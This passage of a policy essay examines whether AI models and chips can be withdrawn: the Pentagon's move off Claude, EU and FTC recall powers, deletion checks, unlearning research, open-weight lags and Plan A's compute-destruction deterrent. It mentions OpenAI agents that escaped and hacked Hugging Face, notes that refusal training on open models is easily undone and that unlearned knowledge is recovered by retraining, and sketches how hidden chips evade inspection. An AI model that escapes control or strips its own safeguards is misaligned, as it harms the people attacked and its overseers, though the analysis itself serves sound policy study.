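The appeals court relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky suppliers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Its ruling conflicts less than it seems to with the San Francisco judge's. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the judge let the Pentagon choose another supplier but did not let it punish Anthropic by telling contractors to cut unrelated business with the company.

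The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the military used Claude in the war. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reports that Claude was part of Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that helps the military find and rank targets. This did not breach Trump's order, because it fell within the six months he had allowed. But it shows how little an order to withdraw a model can change at first. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

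By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out on 2 September, and BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) puts the end of the withdrawal about a month after that. That is still fairly quick for software so deeply built into military systems.

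The military replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, xAI and other companies that accepted its terms, and did not reduce its use of AI. A rollback that covers one supplier mostly moves the activity to others, in this case to suppliers with fewer contractual restrictions. To reduce AI's role in choosing targets, a government would have to limit the use of any model for that purpose.

### Who can order a withdrawal?

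The European Union has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. Withdrawal keeps a model from reaching new customers, and recall also takes it away from those who already have it. Before making a request, the Commission can evaluate the model, and it can accept binding promises from the provider instead. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

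The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Under the law's recitals, which guide interpretation, a model may not count as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore keep using a recalled model for internal research, where withdrawal is hardest to check.

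American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy models, but for a different reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its settlements sometimes require a company to delete whatever it built with improperly obtained data:

- In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete face recognition models that it had trained on customers' photos without proper consent.
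- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data that it had collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models built from its shoppers' images and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

None of these was a frontier model, and a small company can replace a specialised model fairly easily. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model trained without the photos. The FTC's power also depends on how a company obtained its data or treated its customers, so it might not be able to order the withdrawal of a dangerous model that was built and sold lawfully.

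In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed safety tests for frontier models, comparing them to aircraft, which must pass such tests before they fly. Independent testers would examine large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed". The government could act only on those four risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

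The export control order tested Anthropic's view that same month. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw, but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The two positions are consistent. The order concerned cybersecurity, one of Amodei's four risks, but the letter gave no details of the danger and rested on no independent assessment. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them but did not say what would justify doing so.

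The heads of the other two leading laboratories also want outside testing, but disagree about who should decide. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman wants an international forum that certifies countries and companies. Only Amodei's version would give the federal government power to block releases from the first day, which makes it the strongest and also the easiest to abuse. Critics of all three fear rules that only large companies can meet.

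### Can outsiders check that a model is gone?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, millions of people could see it. No inspector has to enter a building to check that a public service has ended, much as no inspector had to enter the Soviet Union to count its missile silos. What happens inside the company is much harder to check:

| Step | What outsiders can see | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
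| End of public service | Almost everything | Tests for the same model under another name |
| Removal from one customer | Little, unless someone talks | Audits of the customer and its contractors |
| End of internal use | Almost nothing | Evaluators inside the company, or records of what its chips run |
| Deletion of known copies | Nothing | Checks on every device that held the weights |
| Deletion of all copies | Nothing | No known method |

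A developer that withdraws a model from customers can still use it internally to help build its successors, and could speed up that work with the chips that had been serving those customers.

An inspector can verify deletion on a single device. Perito and Tsudik worked out a method for small embedded computers in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then requests a result that the device can compute only if it has stored all the data. Because random data cannot be compressed, a 10-terabyte drive that stores 10 terabytes of it has no room left for a 1-terabyte model.

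The proof works only if the inspector knows exactly how much memory the device has and can stop it from getting help from another machine. Both are much harder to ensure in a data centre than in a small sensor. The method also does not cover a drive that the company never declared, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The FTC took a simpler approach with Everalbum, requiring the company to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. A false statement could send someone to prison, which is a good deterrent for a company under American law but not for a foreign government.

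It is also hard to prove that a company has removed the influence of particular data from a model and kept the rest. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training on different data can produce the same weights. An auditor therefore has to check how the company trained the model, rather than just examine the finished model.

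Secret copies of a model are less useful than secret missiles in one respect, because a stored model does nothing until someone runs it. Running a frontier model for many users takes a lot of chips. Inspectors who cannot find the file might still notice those chips in use, but they would probably miss a few machines running the model for a small team.

### Removing one dangerous ability

If developers could remove a single ability, such as knowledge of how to make biological weapons, they could withdraw the danger and leave the useful model in service. Researchers call this unlearning. Li and colleagues tested it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), using multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Their method scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material and tries to leave the rest unchanged. These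 were the results for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model:

| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| General knowledge | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on these four-choice questions, so the method removed most of the model's visible advantage over guessing while doing very little other damage. But most of the knowledge was still there. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), recovered most of it by training such a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger ran a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on the others. The models regained 88 percent of their original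 accuracy, which they could not have done if those other facts had been removed.

Two later approaches are harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that material, although they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability and then trained a partly reset copy to imitate the suppressed model. In small experiments, this worked about as well as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power.

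Both approaches involve building something close to a new model. A developer whose model is already in service can add filters in days, weaken an ability in a way that others can reverse, or pay for most of a new training run. Filters are a sensible choice while only the developer holds the weights, because nobody else can retrain the model and the developer can fix each new gap. But they are poor evidence of compliance with a treaty, since the developer can remove them at any time. Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

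### When is withdrawal worth the cost?

The harm that a withdrawal prevents depends on what people use instead. Suppose a model would help criminals carry out ten serious attacks a year, and they could manage nine of them with the next best model. Withdrawing the first model would prevent only one attack a year. Honest users can switch too, so they lose only the benefits that the next best model can't provide. Withdrawal is most worthwhile when a model is far better than every alternative at something dangerous and only slightly better at everything else.

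Mythos's large lead in hacking justified restricting it, but also made it valuable to people who defend computer systems. Technology leaders who asked the government to lift the June order wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic's own restriction handled this problem better than the government's order because it gave defenders access before the public.

Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive the longer it stays in use, because people come to depend on it. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. An organisation with several suppliers can keep working if it loses one, which makes it easier to withdraw any one model but not all of them. The amount of notice also matters. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users about two weeks and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days, while Fable's customers had no warning. Sudden withdrawal makes sense if an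 attack is under way or a model is out of control, but it was hard to justify in Fable's case because weaker models shared the flaw.

The power to switch a model off also deters some customers from using it. The appeals court majority that upheld the Pentagon's decision cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The June order raised a similar concern among foreign governments. The EU lost access to Mythos only days after gaining it, and Brookings quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calling the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. By 2026 some 46 countries were already paying for about 135 projects to build their own AI.

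Each sudden withdrawal gives customers another reason to choose models that run on their own machines, where no company or foreign government can switch them off. A predictable process with published criteria, like the one Amodei proposes, would weaken that incentive, though governments that distrust Washington would still have it.

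## Released model weights and installed chips

Neither a developer nor a government can take back a model that customers run on their own machines, so downloaded models limit how far a rollback of AI could go. Governments could also try to reduce the stock of chips that models run on. Chips are much easier to find than files, but their owners would lose far more by giving them up.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

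A company that hosts its own model can ban users who misuse it, improve its safeguards or switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A government could order websites to remove the weights, which would stop casual users but would not remove copies already on private drives. A legal recall would work only on holders the government could identify.

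The safeguards on open models are also easy to remove or bypass. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 run on computers that Anthropic controls, but people who run an open model themselves can leave such filters out. A developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal.

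### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models usually match the best closed ones after a few months. AISI measured this lag on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model released in June 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

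| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on single hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models overall, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
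| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has probably narrowed. Simon Willison reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

These tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, so the private results are probably more accurate. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports that newer results from Artificial Analysis also suggest Chinese open models are weaker than earlier estimates implied. The true lag is probably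 three to ten months, depending on the ability.

### The deadline for withdrawing a closed model

Suppose a company releases a dangerous model in January, the government notices the danger in March, the company withdraws the model in April, and an open model matches it in July. The public loses access to the dangerous ability for three months. After July, the withdrawal mostly inconveniences honest customers, because anyone who wants that ability can download the open model.

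This leaves very little time. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude after President Trump's order, longer than most of the lags in the table.

A company gains more time if it restricts a model from the start, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so they would have matched Mythos between August and November. But AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open developers can reproduce a jump as large as Mythos. It sees the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems using the best closed models.

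Early restriction could also lengthen the lag. Open developers learn from closed models, partly by training on their answers, and they have less to copy from a model that the public never uses.

It is already too late to withdraw some dangerous abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. American companies could not remove that ability by withdrawing their own models.

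### What it takes to run an open model

The largest open models do not fit on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as 闫 (2026) reports in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so running it would require at least 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would reduce the minimum to 18 chips, just over the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Newer chips have more memory, so the limit would not reliably prevent people from running such models privately.

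Smaller models need much less hardware. In *Going Deeply into the Weeds & Standing Up a New Local LLM*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) describes testing four of them on one expensive laptop. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

These small models limit how far any rollback could go. Even if governments shut every data centre, people could still run models about as good as the best ones from perhaps a year earlier. The capability left after a rollback would keep rising until developers stopped releasing better small models.

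However, many uses of AI need a lot of computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Serving millions of people, running thousands of AI researchers at once and training a successor model all require large data centres. Governments could therefore end most use of open models by controlling those centres, without finding any copies of the weights.

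This would do much less to limit crime, because an attacker may need only one copy running for a few hours. AISI calculated that a long attempt at one of its simulated network attacks would cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

### The case for open release

Nobody can withdraw an open model, which is also one of its main attractions. AISI points out that users can build on it without fearing that the provider will change or retire it. They can also keep their data private and adapt the model to their own needs, and some safety research is possible only with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers use a small model to diagnose diseased cassava plants on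 phones with no signal.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agents hacked in July 2026, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals cannot change tactics within a week, as criminals can.

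There is also a political argument for wide access. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sees it as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI. Dario Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them, but he has not called for a general ban on open weights.

The case for releasing a model's weights is strong when its abilities are harmless or already widespread, as in all of Mozilla's examples here. It is weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because the release leaves defenders no more time to prepare. Governments cannot undo a release, so the only limit that works reliably for open weights is a cap that stops further releases.

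### Finding the chips

Chips can't be copied the way model weights can. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, only a few factories make them, and most of the chips go into data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide. Daniel Kokotajlo, Plan A's lead author, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

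Plan A would use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to trace chips outside obvious sites. It estimates that 98.5 percent of all existing chips would be located, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would then move these chips to licensed data centres and could inspect the centres in each other's territory. Auditors at the factories would make sure that new chips went to licensed centres too. Equipment to monitor the chips' activity would take another year or two to develop and, by the plan's estimate, would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

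MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would have intelligence agencies and police combine sales records with mandatory reports from owners, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Owners of clusters above the treaty's limit would then have to move them into monitored sites. Inspectors would need regular physical access until engineers developed secure monitoring that works inside the chip.

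Smuggling makes both plans harder. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government can show its chips to American inspectors only if it knows where they are, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them from everyone. He wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the United States has hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to see whether they ended up in China. Chinese resellers have learned to check for the trackers, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers*.

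### How much the missing chips would matter

*Plan A* estimates that a secret Chinese project that started a year before the deal could collect between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Together, the two figures imply an expected world stock equivalent to more than 100 million H100s when the deal starts, around 2030.

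A small share of such a large stock is still a lot of chips. A secret project with 1.5 million H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run in less than 12 minutes.

Plan A treats this as tolerable because the monitored projects would have far more computing power and would stay ahead. It predicts that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo adds that if a hidden project could do so in two years, today's companies could do it in a few months, so the world without a deal would be even more dangerous. But Plan A's authors disagreed about secret projects and remain very uncertain about them.

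The argument also depends on everyone else keeping their chips. As with missiles, deep cuts make a small hidden stock more important. If one country hid 1.5 percent of the world's chips and all the others were then reduced, its share of what remained would grow quickly:

| Cut in the declared stock | Hidden share of the remaining chips |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 percent |
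| 90 percent | 13 percent |
| 99 percent | 60 percent |

Inspectors who are good enough for a freeze or a modest cut would therefore not be good enough for near-elimination.

### Switching chips off or destroying them

Governments could scrap surplus chips while inspectors watched, much as the superpowers did with missiles. This would achieve little unless governments also limited production. In Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. At that rate, factories could replace every chip in about five months. At the slower growth rates in Plan A after 2034, they would need one to three years.

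Plan A would let both countries keep building data centres during the deal, so a race after its collapse would be faster. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day. These estimates assume that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. They also use Plan A's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes AI improve itself about five times faster.

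To prevent this, Plan A proposes what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. It could do so in two ways, and Kokotajlo recommends using both:

- New American chips would work only as long as they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need messages from the United States.
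- Each country would build its new data centres near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the rival could seize them, and the owners would probably destroy the chips first.

The measures would differ in what they cut, what they cost the public and how long they lasted:

| Measure | What it would cut | Cost to the public | How it could be reversed |
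|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to inspected sites | Secret use | Interruptions during the move | The host expels the inspectors |
| Withholding the coded messages | All work on the new chips | Every service on them stops | The rival resumes the messages |
| Destroying the new data centres | Chips built since the deal | Those services stop for months or years | Factories make new chips |
| Destroying the chip factories too | Future supply as well | Shortages well beyond AI | Only by rebuilding the factories |

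None of these measures can single out dangerous work. Kokotajlo estimates that the leading companies now use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. Most of the rest serves customers, so losing a data centre would also stop the customers' work.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating and destroy the chips quickly enough. If AI could reach superintelligence within days, a delay of a few days might be fatal. The cheating country could also disable the off switches in secret or send troops to defend its data centres. To speed up detection, Plan A proposes publishing records of all AI research as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can raise the alarm.

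He worries more that governments would not want to act. Fear of retaliation keeps countries from launching nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since its own data centres would be next. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the country would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, which by the 2030s could be most of the economy.

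The losses would also be unequal. Each country would store its pre-deal chips out of the other's reach. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent, but the United States would have ten times as much computing power in storage as China. Carrying out the threat would therefore take China from about half the American level to a tenth of it, so China would have less reason than the United States to do so.

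Kokotajlo replies that the consequences should be enormous, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over ordinary trade disputes. He thinks a country would still act if it expected to lose everything. He concedes that it might hesitate if superintelligence looked probably safe, and that an American president could call the other countries' bluff. The threat is therefore much less believable when experts disagree about the danger than when the danger is obvious, and disagreement is more likely.

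Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone could stop it.

Putting data centres abroad has mixed effects on the risk of war. Kokotajlo thinks an attack in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than missiles landing outside Washington. But a data centre that a rival can easily destroy is a tempting target in any other conflict, much like a missile in a vulnerable silo. The host countries would also gain power over the chips. A third major AI power would complicate the arrangement, since the United States might have to rely on China to destroy Europe's data centres.

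A simpler option is to stop building data centres and let capability rise slowly through better methods. Davidson prefers this because governments can add chips later, but would find it very hard to give up chips their economies had come to depend on. Kokotajlo calls it a reasonable alternative, but objects that chips can at least be destroyed, while nobody can uninvent a method. Davidson has the better argument unless governments show that they would destroy their chips.

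### What governments have offered

Most of these measures are physically possible, but governments have done very little to prepare for them:

| Step | Could governments do it? | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| Recall published weights | No | – |
| Stop new open releases | Yes, within their own countries | Washington considered a ban and decided against it |
| Trace most chips | Probably | The United States has tracked some shipments |
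| Put chips under foreign inspection | Yes, though monitoring equipment needs more work | No known offer |
| Give a rival an off switch | Perhaps, with new chips | No known offer |
| Destroy their own chips | Yes | No known offer |

The two leading countries are, if anything, moving away from restricting open weights. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models do not cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Chinese state media celebrate open releases, as in People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

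The American trackers were meant to catch smugglers, and neither the United States nor China has proposed reducing its own stock of chips. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely than China to want such a deal, because a country in the lead can more easily persuade itself that all is well.
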